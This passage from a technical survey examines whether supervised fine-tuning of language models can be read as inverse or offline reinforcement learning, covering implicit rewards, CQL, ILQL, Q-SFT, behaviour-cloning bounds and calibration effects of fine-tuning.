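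Adding a constant to the first two logits would raise the total reward of every answer by the same amount, again with no effect on the probabilities. So SFT can determine the differences in total reward between answers to one prompt, but not the totals or how they are divided among the tokens. Rafailov and colleagues acknowledge the free constant and point out that all the shifted rewards lead to the same preferences between answers.

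Real networks have this freedom too. In a plain output layer, the logit for token a is the dot product of a vector h(s), which represents the text so far, and a vector w_a for that token. Adding the same vector u to every w_a raises all the logits in state s by u·h(s). If the output vectors are separate from the input embeddings, this changes no probabilities but shifts V(s) by a different amount in each state.

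SFT also doesn't push the constant towards any particular value. Its gradients on the logits in a state sum to zero, so they don't change the average logit. In the Canberra example, the soft value V fell from 2.408 to 2.351 even though the demonstrated token's logit rose. This happened because the step made the distribution more even, and for a fixed average logit, V is lowest when all tokens are equally likely. V would rise again if training continued until "Canberra" had nearly all the probability. Here V changes only with how uneven the distribution is. In a real network, the average logit can also drift as a side effect of changes to shared parameters, and a loss on V itself, like the one in supervised optimism correction, can change it directly.

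### SFT as inverse Q-learning

Inverse reinforcement learning starts with demonstrations and looks for a reward that would explain them. This suits text because only the reward is missing, as *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) observes. In *Beyond Imitation*, Li, Vu and colleagues show that SFT is a special case of inverse soft Q-learning (IQ-Learn), an inverse reinforcement learning method that Garg and colleagues introduced in 2021.

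The method sets up a contest between a reward r and a policy π over the quantity

L(π,r) = E_demo[Σ_t r] − E_π[Σ_t r] − H(π) − ψ(r)

where H(π) is the policy's total entropy and ψ a penalty on the reward. The reward tries to make L large by favouring the demonstrations over the policy's answers. The policy tries to make L small by earning reward and staying random. For any given reward, the policy's best reply is π_Q, the softmax of the soft Q-function. Substituting it, writing r as Q(s,a) − V(s′) and dropping the penalty leaves an objective in Q alone:

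J(Q) = E_demo[ Σ_t (Q(s_t,a_t) − V(s_{t+1})) ] − E[V(s₀)]

As in the proof of the bijection, the V terms cancel along each demonstration, and the result is

J(Q) = E_demo[ Σ_t log π_Q(a_t|s_t) ]

Maximising this is the same as minimising the SFT loss, so the equivalence is exact. But the cancellation that proves it also removes V from the objective, so all three columns of the table score equally well under IQ-Learn without a penalty.

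Li, Xu and colleagues (2025) had published nearly the same equivalence in *Generalist Reward Models* in June, four months earlier. In their proposition, they correctly call the logits "a solution" to the inverse problem. They also accept that nobody could recover the true reward even with full knowledge of the demonstrator's policy, because many rewards produce the same policy.

They therefore bound the error in comparisons between two answers to the same prompt, where the free constants cancel. Suppose the demonstrator is soft-optimal for the true reward, and the model matches all the demonstrator's token log-probabilities to within ε. At a temperature of 1, the preference probabilities from the model's implicit reward are then off by at most Hε/2, where H is the answer length. For 500 tokens and ε = 0.01, this bound is 2.5, which is uninformative because two probabilities can't differ by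 more than 1. The assumption about the demonstrator is even harder to accept, because it requires people to write each answer with a probability proportional to the exponential of its true reward.

A penalty on the reward can settle the constant. Wulfmeier, Bloesch and colleagues (2024), in *Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, kept the penalty and rewrote IQ-Learn as the SFT loss plus

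λ · (V(s) + log π(a|s) − γV(s′))²

averaged over the demonstrated tokens. Without discounting, the expression in brackets is the implicit reward, so this term favours small rewards. If the demonstrations follow the same probabilities as the model in the A–B example, the smallest average squared reward comes from giving 0.081 to A, 0.081 to C or D, and −0.243 to B. That is a unique answer, but it comes from the preference for small rewards. The demonstrations contain no evidence that A and C deserve equal credit.

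Setting λ to zero removes the penalty and gives ordinary SFT. Wulfmeier and colleagues compared SFT with the penalised version on summarisation and school maths, using several sizes of Google's T5 model. They found that the penalty brought small gains in performance, most clearly in maths. *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* moves further from SFT and uses adversarial training to infer a reward for the steps in experts' reasoning.

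### The theorem on reward error

*Beyond Imitation* also has a theorem which seems to show that a reward learned this way is reliable. Let ρ_π record how often a policy visits each state and takes each action there, and let ρ_E do the same for the demonstrator. Let r̂(π) be the reward's best reply to π in the contest, and r* the reward at the solution. If the penalty ψ is μ-strongly convex, meaning that it curves upwards at a rate of at least μ in every direction, then

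‖r̂(π) − r*‖ ≤ (1/μ) · ‖ρ_π − ρ_E‖

The paper concludes that near the solution, learning the reward is at least as stable as learning the policy.

The theorem does not cover SFT, because it requires μ to be greater than zero, while the equivalence with SFT requires the penalty to vanish, which makes the right-hand side divide by zero. A different proof would not fix this, because r̂(π) is not well defined without a penalty. If the policy takes some step less often than the demonstrator, that step's reward can be raised without limit in the contest, so r̂(π) does not exist. If the policy matches the demonstrator exactly, all rewards do equally well, so r̂(π) is not unique.

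Even with a penalty, the proof has a problem because it assumes that the policy at the solution visits the same states and actions as the demonstrator. Under this assumption, the first-order condition for the reward becomes ∇ψ(r*) = 0, which makes r* the reward with the smallest penalty, whatever the demonstrations contain. If ψ is a multiple of the sum of squared rewards, r* is zero everywhere, and the matching soft-optimal policy gives every possible answer the same probability, which no useful demonstrator does. Replacing ρ_E with the visits of the policy at the solution repairs the bound, but the bound still doesn't apply to rewards from unpenalised SFT.

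### Dense-Path REINFORCE

The experiment in *Beyond Imitation* deserves separate attention, because a reward can be useful without a theorem behind it. Using an SFT model's implicit reward to improve that same model looks impossible at first. In the entropy-regularised setting the model is already the optimal policy for this reward. Dense-Path REINFORCE, the paper's method, gets around this by changing both the objective and the reward. It has no entropy bonus, and it gives each token the reward

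r̂(s,a) = log π_SFT(a|s) − log π_half(a|s)

where π_half is a copy of the model saved halfway through SFT. A token earns a positive reward if the second half of training made it more probable. The free constant causes no trouble, because the formula contains only probabilities. For the same reason, the method doesn't depend on the logits being a Q-function.

Li, Vu and colleagues fine-tuned four pretrained models on 100,000 demonstrations from Open-Orca, a public dataset with many answers by other language models. Each fine-tuned model then wrote its own answers to the same prompts. The researchers trained it further on these answers with REINFORCE, a policy-gradient method that adjusted each token's log-probability in proportion to the sum of the rewards r̂ from that token to the end of the answer. On three sets of test prompts, GPT-4o chose between the new model's answer and the SFT model's,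 with ties counting as half a win. A fourth test, MT-Bench, scores answers from 1 to 10.

| Pretrained model | AlpacaEval win rate | Arena-Hard win rate | LIMA win rate | MT-Bench, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 60.6% | 62.5% | 62.7% | 5.74, 6.01 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 57.3% | 55.2% | 59.8% | 6.83, 7.29 |
| Mistral 7B v0.1 | 61.0% | 60.7% | 59.3% | 5.23, 5.65 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 66.7% | 58.9% | 66.8% | 5.32, 5.54 |

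The new model won more than half the comparisons every time. It also had higher win rates than two other methods that use only demonstrations, SPIN and GSIL, on all three prompt sets. So the same data could still improve the model after SFT. It is much less clear whether the improvement comes from recovering the demonstrators' reward.

In one of three ablations, the model received the entire reward at the end of the answer. Win rates fell by 0.6 to 5.8 points on three of the models and by 11 to 14 points on Mistral, which then did worse than plain SFT. The paper takes this as evidence that token-level rewards improve credit assignment. But the two versions differ only by the rewards of earlier tokens, which are already fixed when the model chooses the next one. These rewards therefore act as a baseline and leave the expected policy gradient unchanged. Apart from the effects of clipping and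 similar adjustments in the training code, the token-level version can help only by reducing noise. That is useful in practice, but it doesn't show that the reward of any individual token is right.

In another ablation, putting the V terms back into the reward lowered win rates by 1.8 to 8.9 points. Restoring them also changes only the noise in the gradient, since shaping does not affect the expected gradient.

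Removing the halfway model does change the objective. With log π_SFT alone as the reward, win rates against the SFT model dropped to between 40.3 and 50.6 per cent. Li, Vu and colleagues explain that log-probabilities are never positive, so each extra token lowers the total reward and the model learns to stop early. Yet log π_SFT is, up to shaping, the reward that follows from the equivalence with IQ-Learn. The successful reward needed the halfway model, which is not part of that equivalence.

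There is a simpler way to understand the successful version. If we maximise r̂ with a penalty of strength λ for moving away from the SFT model, the best policy gives each answer a probability proportional to

π_SFT(y|x) · (π_SFT(y|x) / π_half(y|x))^(1/λ)

The method moves the model further in the direction it was already moving between the halfway point and the end of SFT. If that direction was good, this may help for a while, whether or not r̂ resembles anything the demonstrators wanted. The paper's description of the reward as a measure of "incremental competence" is close to this interpretation.

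All the win rates come from a model's judgement of general helpfulness, so they don't test whether r̂ detects errors. The paper gives one example of error detection, using a problem in which a worker earns $10 an hour for 40 hours and 1.2 times as much for another 5. It changes the overtime factor in a correct solution from 1.2 to 2.2, and the reward is low at the wrong digit. More examples, with counts of missed errors and false alarms, would be much stronger evidence.

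### Implicit reward and correctness

Every language model is soft-optimal for some reward, and its logits are the Q-function of that reward once the constant in each state is fixed. This doesn't imply that the logits estimate the chance of a correct answer, though it's easy to infer that it does. *LC-ERD* (2026), for instance, derives the match between logits and soft Q-values, then concludes that pretraining builds a reward which "characterizes the logical consistency of the data", although nothing in the derivation refers to logic or consistency.

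Values can measure correctness if the reward does, as in *Unleashing Implicit Rewards* (2026), where a verifier gives each answer a reward of 1 if it is correct and 0 if not. Without an entropy bonus, the value of an unfinished answer is then the probability that the policy will complete it correctly. Learning that value requires the verifier's rewards, which SFT does not use.

If a model perfectly fits the earlier dataset of 70 "Sydney" and 30 "Canberra" answers, its implicit reward is higher for "Sydney" than for "Canberra" by ln(70/30), or about 0.847. This is the correct implicit reward for that model, and it measures how often the demonstrators gave each answer.

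Even when all the demonstrations are correct, the logits can't be the soft Q-function of a 0-or-1 correctness reward at a temperature of 1. If they were, two answers to the same prompt would differ in total reward by the difference in their log-probabilities. All correct answers would then need the same probability, however clumsy or long, and each would be only e, or about 2.7, times as likely as any one wrong answer. If answers were a single token and only one token in a vocabulary of 50,000 were correct, the soft-optimal policy would be right about 0.005 per cent of the time. A lower temperature would make wrong answers less likely, but all correct ones would still be equally likely. A fine-tuned model that strongly prefers "It is Canberra" to an equally correct but unusual sentence is therefore not soft-optimal for this reward at any temperature. Zhang and colleagues use the correctness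 reward and also read the logits as a Q-function, but the two can't both describe such a model.

A language model may still contain a good deal of information about correctness. One special case of the reward used by Li, Xu and colleagues is the log-probability that the model answers "Yes" when given a question and an answer and asked whether the answer is correct. If the model can distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones, this log-probability is informative. But it comes from the model's reply to a second question. The logits that produced the original answer rank it by how likely the model was to write it, so a search for the highest total log-probability looks for the most likely answer, whether or not it is correct.

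## Does supervised fine-tuning do what offline reinforcement learning algorithms do?

Conservative Q-learning (CQL), a well-known offline algorithm, has a loss with two terms, one of which is exactly the SFT loss. Only the other term, the Bellman error, contains a reward. SFT can therefore learn which tokens the demonstrators chose, but not which of their answers were better.

### Conservative Q-learning

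Q-learning values the next state by taking the highest Q-value over all actions, including actions that never appear in the dataset. If the network's guess for such an action is too high, the maximum selects it, and an offline learner can't try the action to find out. Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, add a penalty that lowers Q-values in general but raises those of recorded actions. For a recorded step from s to s′ with action a, one version of their loss is

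α · [ log Σ_b exp Q(s,b) − Q(s,a) ] + ½ · [ Q(s,a) − r(s,a) − γ max_b Q̂(s′,b) ]²

where α sets the strength of the penalty and Q̂ is the previous estimate of the Q-function, held fixed during the update. The log-sum-exp is a soft maximum, so lowering it mainly means lowering whichever Q-values are currently highest.

If we now read the logits z as Q, the penalty becomes

log Σ_b exp z(s,b) − z(s,a) = −log π(a|s)

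which is the SFT loss for one token, with no approximation. Snell, Kostrikov and colleagues (2022), in *Offline RL for Natural Language Generation with Implicit Language Q Learning*, pointed out this equivalence three years before the papers that read SFT as offline reinforcement learning. CQL on text is thus α times the SFT loss plus a squared Bellman error.

The earlier dataset of 70 "Sydney" answers with reward 0 and 30 "Canberra" answers with reward 1 shows how the two terms compete. If we treat each answer as a single action, the Bellman error is the difference between Q and the reward. The table gives the Q-values that minimise the loss when we consider only the two recorded answers.

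| Penalty strength α | Q of "Sydney" | Q of "Canberra" | Softmax probability of "Canberra" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.73 |
| 0.1 | 0.06 | 0.87 | 0.69 |
| 1 | 0.29 | 0.32 | 0.51 |
| 10 | 0.51 | −0.18 | 0.34 |
| SFT loss alone | any value c | c − 0.85 | 0.30 |

With α at 0, the Q-values equal the rewards, but nothing restrains the Q-value of "Melbourne", which isn't in the data. As α grows, the policy approaches the 70–30 split that SFT learns, and the wrong answer becomes more likely than the right one.

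The values in the last row also have no fixed level, because SFT does not determine the constant in each state. The Bellman error does determine it in the first four rows, where the average Q-value of the recorded answers is 0.3, equal to the average reward up to rounding.

Kumar, Zhou and colleagues prove that CQL's estimates are conservative, meaning that with a large enough α, the learned value of a policy doesn't exceed its true value. The proof needs the Bellman error, because the true value depends on the reward. In SFT, adding 1,000 to every logit in a state doesn't change the loss, but the logits, read as Q-values, would then exceed any value a 0-or-1 reward allows. SFT therefore has CQL's conservative penalty but doesn't guarantee conservative estimates. Later work on CQL also keeps a term for reward. *Peng's Q(λ) for Conservative Value Estimation in Offline Reinforcement Learning*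 (Kim and Oh, 2026) replaces the one-step target with one that uses several steps of the recorded trajectory, which brings the values closer to those of the policy that produced the data.

### The missing Bellman error

The Bellman error matters most when a reward arrives many tokens after the choice that earned it. Suppose half the recorded answers are "It is Canberra" and half are "It is Sydney", and each answer is rewarded only at the end, with 1 for Canberra and 0 for Sydney. Q-learning first assigns these values to the ends of the answers, then to the city names. It then gives "is" a value of 1, because the best recorded continuation earns 1. In SFT, the gradient at each prefix depends only on the model's probabilities and the next recorded token, so it would be the same if the Sydney answers had earned the reward instead.

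A model's logits can serve as Q-values in training once rewards are available. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Trajectory Bellman Residual Minimization*, add up the Bellman errors of all the tokens in an answer and then square the sum. The soft values cancel along the answer, except the one for the prompt, which leaves

[ V(x) + log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) − r(y)/β ]²

where π_ref is a reference model and β controls how closely the policy stays to it. An answer with a higher reward now needs a higher log-probability relative to the reference. On six mathematics benchmarks, the method's average score was 1.3 percentage points above that of GRPO, a common policy-gradient method. Yuan and colleagues generated an answer per prompt during training and scored it, so the result shows that logits can learn values from rewards, not that SFT has done so.

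If we remove the rewards but keep the Bellman error, we get something close to the penalised SFT that Wulfmeier and colleagues tested. Their penalty is the squared soft Bellman error with every reward set to zero.

SFT most resembles an offline algorithm when every demonstration is successful. Suppose each prompt has one answer, its final reward is 1 and there is no discounting. CQL then gives every recorded token a Q-value of 1 and drives all other tokens' values down, so its policy reproduces the demonstration, as SFT's does. But the two policies agree because every recorded answer has the same reward, which leaves no contrast in the data between better and worse answers.

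When a prompt has several successful answers, the rewards also don't distinguish between them. If 70 demonstrations use answer A and 30 use answer B, minimising the Bellman error moves both values towards 1, and A is favoured only because it appears more often. The rewards don't show whether an answer outside the dataset would succeed either. CQL and SFT both make unrecorded answers less likely, which is a cautious assumption that the data have not established.

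### Recombining parts of trajectories

Offline algorithms sometimes outperform every trajectory in their data by combining parts of different trajectories, which researchers call stitching. For example, one recorded run in a maze might go from the entrance to a junction and then into a dead end, while another starts elsewhere, passes the same junction and reaches the exit. Neither run goes from the entrance to the exit, but Q-learning can carry the exit's value back to the junction and from there to the entrance.

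Kumar, Zhou and colleagues compared behaviour cloning with CQL, an offline reinforcement learning algorithm, on a simulated four-legged robot navigating mazes. On the four medium and large mazes, cloning scored 0 and CQL scored between 14.9 and 61.2, where 100 is expert performance. On one dataset from a simulated kitchen, where a robot arm has to complete several tasks in sequence, cloning scored 33.8 and CQL scored 49.8.

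Unlike paths through a maze, two texts that diverge never meet again, because the states of the token-level MDP form a tree. Suppose one solution sets up an equation correctly and then makes an arithmetic mistake, while another sets up the same equation in different words and finishes correctly. A person would combine them, but in the token-level MDP the first solution's setup is a prefix with no recorded successful continuation, so its value is 0.

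In a single-turn task with a deterministic reward, following only recorded transitions from a prompt to the end of an answer always reproduces an answer in the dataset. Exact Q-learning restricted to those transitions can therefore find the best recorded answer to a prompt, but nothing better. Cloning only that answer would work equally well.

Any stitching in text must come from the network's ability to generalise. If the network represents two differently worded setups similarly, what it has learned about continuing one may transfer to the other. An SFT model can generalise in this way too. Rewards help by distinguishing good continuations from bad ones.

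### Implicit language Q-learning

Snell and colleagues designed implicit language Q-learning (ILQL) to use rewards in token-level data. They first fine-tune a language model on the data with ordinary SFT, then train a second network to output Q and a separate value V. The loss for the second network has three parts:

(r + γV(s′) − Q(s,a))² + expectile loss of (Q̂(s,a) − V(s)) − α log softmax Q(s,a)

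The first part propagates rewards backwards and the last is the CQL penalty. The expectile loss is a lopsided squared error that makes V approximate the highest Q-value among recorded actions, which avoids maximising over unrecorded ones. At a setting of 0.9, it weights an underestimate nine times as heavily as an overestimate. With Q-values of 0 for the 70 "Sydney" answers and 1 for the 30 "Canberra" answers, V would be 0.30 under an ordinary squared error, 0.79 at a setting of 0.9 and 0.98 at 0.99.

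To generate text, ILQL adds β(Q − V) to the SFT model's log-probability for each token and then normalises. V is the same for every token in a given state, so normalising cancels it. In the Australia example, with exact Q-values and β = 4, the probability of "Canberra" rises from 0.30 to 0.96. SFT thus provides one part of this offline algorithm, a model of what people tend to write, and the second network provides the information about reward.

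Valuing an opening by the maximum score of its continuations instead of the average can change which opening looks best. Snell and colleagues illustrate this with film reviews. To put made-up numbers on their example, suppose 50 reviews begin "The movie was" and all score 0.7, while 50 begin "The movie wasn't", of which 45 score 0 and 5 score 1. The average after "wasn't" is only 0.1, so a method that uses the average chooses "was". ILQL is designed to value "wasn't" at close to 1. The best reviews are already in the data, so this isn't stitching.

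In their main dialogue experiment, a model asked questions to identify an image. Its reward was −1 for each turn in which the image was still unidentified. A second version of the reward also subtracted 2 whenever a question drew a "yes" or "no", and a third penalised other uninformative replies as well.

| Method | Standard reward | Yes/no penalty | Broader penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | −5.25 | −10.85 | −15.16 |
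| SFT on the best dialogues | −5.07 | −7.48 | −9.13 |
| ILQL | −5.21 | −5.57 | −6.57 |

ILQL had no clear advantage under the standard reward, for which the recorded dialogues were already nearly optimal. Its lead was large when the reward changed and many recorded questions became bad choices. With the yes/no penalty, a token-level version of CQL scored −7.32, which was better than SFT but much worse than ILQL. The experiments used GPT-2 small, a very weak model by current standards, so the pattern across rewards is more informative than the size of the gains.

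### Q-learning through a weighted SFT loss

ILQL needs new output layers for Q and V. *Q-SFT* instead stores values in the token probabilities themselves. It assumes total rewards between 0 and 1 and begins by training a model π_β on the dataset with ordinary SFT. A second model p, initialised from the same pretrained network, then learns from a target for each recorded token:

w = r(s,a) + γ max_b [ p(b|s′) / π_β(b|s′) ]

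where a slowly updated copy of p supplies the probabilities in the target. The loss is

−w log p(a|s) − Σ_{b≠a} [ (1 − w) / (|A| − 1) ] log p(b|s)

where |A| is the vocabulary size. A token with a target of 1 gets the full SFT loss. A token with a target of 0 gets no support at all, and the loss spreads its weight evenly over the rest of the vocabulary.

Apart from that small spread, the best p(a|s) is w · π_β(a|s), the value of a token times how often it occurs. Dividing by π_β in the next target recovers the value, so a reward at the end of an answer can propagate back to its first token. In the Australia example, p gives "Canberra" 0.30 × 1 = 0.30 and "Sydney" 0.70 × 0 = 0, and dividing by π_β recovers their values of 1 and 0.

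If every demonstration earns a reward of 1 at the end and γ is 1, the Q-SFT loss reduces to the SFT loss. The last token has weight w = 1, so p learns to match π_β there. The ratio of p to π_β is then 1, which makes w equal to 1 for the token before, and so on back to the prompt. The offline reading of SFT is therefore exact in this special case, because demonstrations that all succeed give Q-SFT no information to add to the SFT weights.

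When the data include failures, dividing p by π_β can greatly overestimate the value of an unrecorded token. If the spread gives such a token p = 0.00001 while π_β is 0.0000001, the ratio is 100, although no value can exceed 1. An implementation has to keep such tokens from determining the maximum, for example by considering only tokens that the data support.

The paper proves that, without sampling error, p lies between π_β(a|s)Q\*(s,a) and Q\*(s,a) for tokens whose optimal value Q\* isn't negligible. The estimate p is therefore conservative, but it can be far too low for a rare, good token. A token with a true value of 1 that appears 1 per cent of the time might be given an estimate of 0.01. The final policy is proportional to π_β(a|s) exp(β p(a|s)), so it favours valuable tokens less when they are rare.

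In language games, Q-SFT compared favourably with SFT and usually with ILQL. The scores below are average returns, and higher is better.

| Game | Average in the data | SFT | ILQL | Q-SFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 0.21 | 0.11 | 0.09 | 0.15 |
| Wordle | −4.12 | −3.81 | −2.08 | −2.11 |
| Twenty Questions | −17.3 | −17.3 | −14.2 | −13.1 |

SFT matched the data's average in Twenty Questions, as expected from cloning, while Q-SFT used about four fewer questions per game. In chess, none of the methods reached the average of the recorded games. Q-SFT scored 0.63 on a simulated shopping task, compared with 0.55 for SFT. On household tasks, Q-SFT completed 19 per cent of the cleaning jobs and SFT completed none. These tasks have several turns and many poor trajectories, which is where learning from rewards can help most. The results don't show whether Q-SFT would improve on SFT when trained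 on good, single-turn answers.

### When cloning is enough

*Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) makes the best theoretical case for cloning. A cloned model generates from its own prefixes, so small errors might compound, and the lost reward would then grow with the length of the answer. Foster and colleagues show that the logarithmic loss used in SFT can avoid this.

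Their argument looks at complete trajectories. The model can earn less than the demonstrator only if they choose different actions somewhere along the way, so the difference in expected reward is at most R, the largest possible total reward, times the probability of any disagreement. Minimising the log loss fits the distribution of complete trajectories, which in turn limits this probability. For a demonstrator who always makes the same choice in a given state, with n demonstrations and a finite set Π of candidate policies, the shortfall is at most

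8R · log(2|Π|/δ) / n

with probability at least 1 − δ. With a million candidates, R = 1, δ = 0.05 and 10,000 demonstrations, this is 0.014, whether answers have ten tokens or ten thousand.

The result assumes that the complexity of Π doesn't grow with answer length, which is reasonable for a Transformer because it uses the same parameters at every position. It also assumes that Π contains the demonstrator's policy, which is harder to defend when a small model is trained to imitate people with knowledge it lacks. When demonstrators vary their wording, as people do, the bound generally shrinks with the square root of n, so halving it takes four times as many demonstrations. It still doesn't depend explicitly on length if total reward is bounded.

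Foster and colleagues also prove that querying the demonstrator during training can't improve these rates in general. Their guarantee concerns matching the demonstrator, however good or bad it is, whereas offline algorithms with rewards are designed to outperform it.

*When Should We Prefer Offline Reinforcement Learning Over Behavioral Cloning?* (Kumar, Hong and colleagues, 2022) examines when that goal is realistic. C\* is the largest ratio of how often an optimal policy makes a choice to how often the data contain it. If an optimal policy produced the data, C\* is 1, and no offline learner can beat cloning in the worst case without further assumptions. The paper's upper bound on cloning's shortfall includes the term (C\* − 1)H/2, where H is the effective length of the task, so even slightly imperfect data can hurt on long tasks. The corresponding bound for conservative reinforcement learning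 grows more slowly with C\*.

They identify another possible advantage of offline reinforcement learning when only a few states are critical. In most states, many actions are acceptable, and rewards can help a learner recognise them instead of copying the demonstrator's exact mixture. In a mathematical solution, choosing between "so" and "therefore" rarely matters, but choosing the right digit does. SFT has no reward to distinguish the choices that matter from those that don't. This is probably the best argument for reinforcement learning on nearly expert text, though the supporting proof assumes that the data cover every action in every state several times, which no text dataset comes close to doing.

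Their robot experiments show how much the results depend on the data. When both methods had expert demonstrations, CQL without careful tuning often did no better than cloning. In a medium-sized maze, it succeeded 20.8 per cent of the time and cloning 53.2 per cent, though tuning raised CQL to 55.9 per cent. Failed attempts can be extremely useful if the learner knows that they failed. On three manipulation tasks, CQL learned from trajectories that included failures and succeeded 86 to 92 per cent of the time, while cloning, with an equal number of expert trajectories, succeeded 15 to 33 per cent of the time.

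In *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) ask why reinforcement learning should help language models when its reward model is trained on data that could train the policy directly. They mostly study preference data, in which people choose between two answers. If every candidate reward is the sum of some policy's token log-probabilities for the answer, and optimisation is exact, fitting a reward and running entropy-regularised reinforcement learning gives the same policy as maximum likelihood. They also show that a linear variant of SPIN, a method that trains on demonstrations and the model's own answers, has the same expected gradient as SFT, because its extra term is a policy gradient with a constant reward, which averages to zero.

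In practice, the equivalence did not hold. On summaries of Reddit posts, training on the model's own answers, ranked by a learned reward model, beat training directly on the preference pairs. Both methods used the same optimiser, starting model and human data. Swamy and colleagues suggest that judging a summary is simpler than writing one. If so, a model can learn to judge well from less data than it needs to write well, and reinforcement learning searches only among policies that score well under a simple reward model.

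They tested this by making writing about as easy as judging. With two-word summaries, the advantage shrank to about 1 percentage point. It disappeared when the reward was word overlap with a reference summary, which a judge can't compute without effectively knowing the answer. These results fit the explanation, but both tests also replaced the original human preferences with a different source of labels.

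If the explanation is right, calling the logits a Q-function doesn't make SFT's learning problem any easier. A soft Q-function determines the policy, so learning it is as hard as learning the policy. Swamy and colleagues propose that learning a simpler reward first makes the problem easier, but this requires evidence about which answers are better, such as preferences or a verifier's scores.

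## Are fine-tuned models overconfident?

In an ideal case, the SFT loss makes a model's probabilities match how often demonstrators wrote each token. In practice, SFT usually makes a pretrained model more overconfident, but it can make a model already trained with reinforcement learning much less overconfident. These findings are compatible because the experiments measured different things and started from different models.

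### Four kinds of confidence

A language model's confidence can mean the probability it gives the next token, π(a|s), or the probability it gives a whole answer, which is the product of the token probabilities and usually tiny. An answer of 500 tokens, each with a probability of 0.98, has a probability of about 0.00004. A low probability for a whole answer doesn't imply uncertainty about the facts, because a model that almost always names Canberra as Australia's capital may split its probability between "Canberra", "It is Canberra" and many longer sentences.

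Users mostly care about the probability that an answer is correct. In multiple-choice tests, researchers usually calculate it from the probabilities the model assigns to the options. For free text, Xie, Liu and Yao (2026), in *Know When You're Wrong*, ask the model whether its own answer is correct and divide the probability of "Yes" by the combined probability of "Yes" and "No". A model can also state its confidence, for example by writing "90%" after an answer. That number is generated text, and it may not match the token probabilities.

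Confidence in correctness is well calibrated if about 80 per cent of the answers with a confidence of 0.8 are correct, and likewise at every other level. To calculate the expected calibration error (ECE), we sort N answers into bins by confidence and compare each bin's accuracy with its average confidence:

ECE = Σ_b (n_b / N) · |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

where n_b is the number of answers in bin b. Here is an example with 100 answers in two bins:

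| Answers | Correct | Accuracy | Average confidence | Gap | Contribution to ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 26 | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| 60 | 48 | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.15 | 0.09 |

The ECE is 0.11. The model is slightly underconfident in the first bin and overconfident in the second, but ECE adds up the sizes of both errors, so it doesn't show their direction.

A model can have an ECE of zero even if its confidences don't help anyone decide which answers to check. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, point out that it only has to give every answer a confidence equal to its overall accuracy, which in the example would be 0.74 for all 100 answers. Researchers therefore often report AUROC as well, the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong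 one. AUROC is 0.5 on average if confidences are assigned at random, and 1 if every correct answer has a higher confidence than every wrong one.

### What the loss predicts

Suppose demonstrators continue a text with token A 70 per cent of the time and with token B 30 per cent of the time. If the model gives A a probability of q and B the rest, its average loss is

L(q) = −0.7 ln q − 0.3 ln(1 − q)

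| Probability of A | Average loss |
|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.693 |
| 0.70 | 0.611 |
| 0.90 | 0.765 |
| 0.99 | 1.389 |

The derivative, −0.7/q + 0.3/(1 − q), is zero only at q = 0.7. A loss whose average is lowest only at the true probabilities is called a strictly proper scoring rule. Xie and colleagues note that, for any number of tokens, the expected SFT loss equals the KL divergence from the data distribution to the model plus a constant. The best possible model therefore reproduces the data's frequencies.

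Averaged over the demonstrations, the gradient of the SFT loss with respect to A's logit is π(A) − 0.7, so training lowers the logit whenever the model gives A more than 0.7. The loss therefore doesn't push confidence up in general, whereas an exact-match reward does, because it is highest when the model always answers A.

However, this guarantee only covers matching the demonstrators. With the earlier mix of 70 "Sydney" and 30 "Canberra" answers, a perfectly fitted model's preferred answer is always wrong. SFT calibrates a model to the truth when the demonstrations are correct and the uncertainty comes from the questions. Suppose a model can't distinguish between 100 questions, and the correct answer is A for 70 of them and B for the other 30. Its best forecast is again 0.70 for A, but now A is correct 70 per cent of the time.

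### Why practice differs

Most SFT datasets have one answer per prompt, so training pushes the probability of that answer towards 1. The model can learn a lower probability, such as 0.70, only by generalising from similar prompts, but a large network can memorise the answers instead.

Training for several epochs, or passes over the dataset, makes memorisation easier. If tokens A and B start with probability 0.50 each, three gradient steps of size 1 on the logits, all from the same demonstration of A, raise the probability of A to 0.73, then 0.82, then 0.87. The second and third steps make the model more confident in A without any new evidence.

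Several answers per prompt would help, but small samples are often misleading. If three answers are drawn from a population split 70–30 between two answers, there is a 37 per cent chance that all three agree. The model that best fits the data would then give that answer a probability of 1.

The guarantee also covers only text like the training data. Developers often fine-tune on conversations and then test on exam questions, where a model can be badly calibrated even if it fits the conversations perfectly. Huang, Lu and Zeng (2025), in *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing*, blame this mismatch for much of the overconfidence they found. They cite a theorem that gives an upper bound on calibration error on new data. The bound gets looser as a model's internal features become less diverse, and they cite earlier work in which fine-tuning reduced that diversity.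 But a looser upper bound doesn't imply a larger error, and the theorem makes strong assumptions, including that pairs of features follow a Gaussian distribution. The explanation is plausible but needs more direct evidence.

### Starting from a pretrained model

Huang and colleagues compared open pretrained models with their instruction-tuned versions on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects. The instruction-tuned models were visibly more overconfident. But companies often train released models on human preferences after SFT, so such comparisons don't always isolate the effect of SFT.

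Huang, Lu and colleagues published a better-controlled test in *Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning* (January 2026). They fine-tuned three pretrained models on either OpenHermes or Tulu3, two general instruction datasets, and measured ECE before and after on GlobalMMLU, which has four-option exam questions in 42 languages, and MMLU-ProX, which has questions with up to ten options in 29 languages.

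| Model and test | Pretrained | After SFT on OpenHermes | After SFT on Tulu3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, GlobalMMLU | 0.051 | 0.317 | 0.185 |
| Mistral 7B, GlobalMMLU | 0.041 | 0.053 | 0.066 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, GlobalMMLU | 0.023 | 0.071 | 0.073 |
| Gemma 2 2B, MMLU-ProX | 0.040 | 0.171 | 0.100 |
| Mistral 7B, MMLU-ProX | 0.150 | 0.132 | 0.129 |
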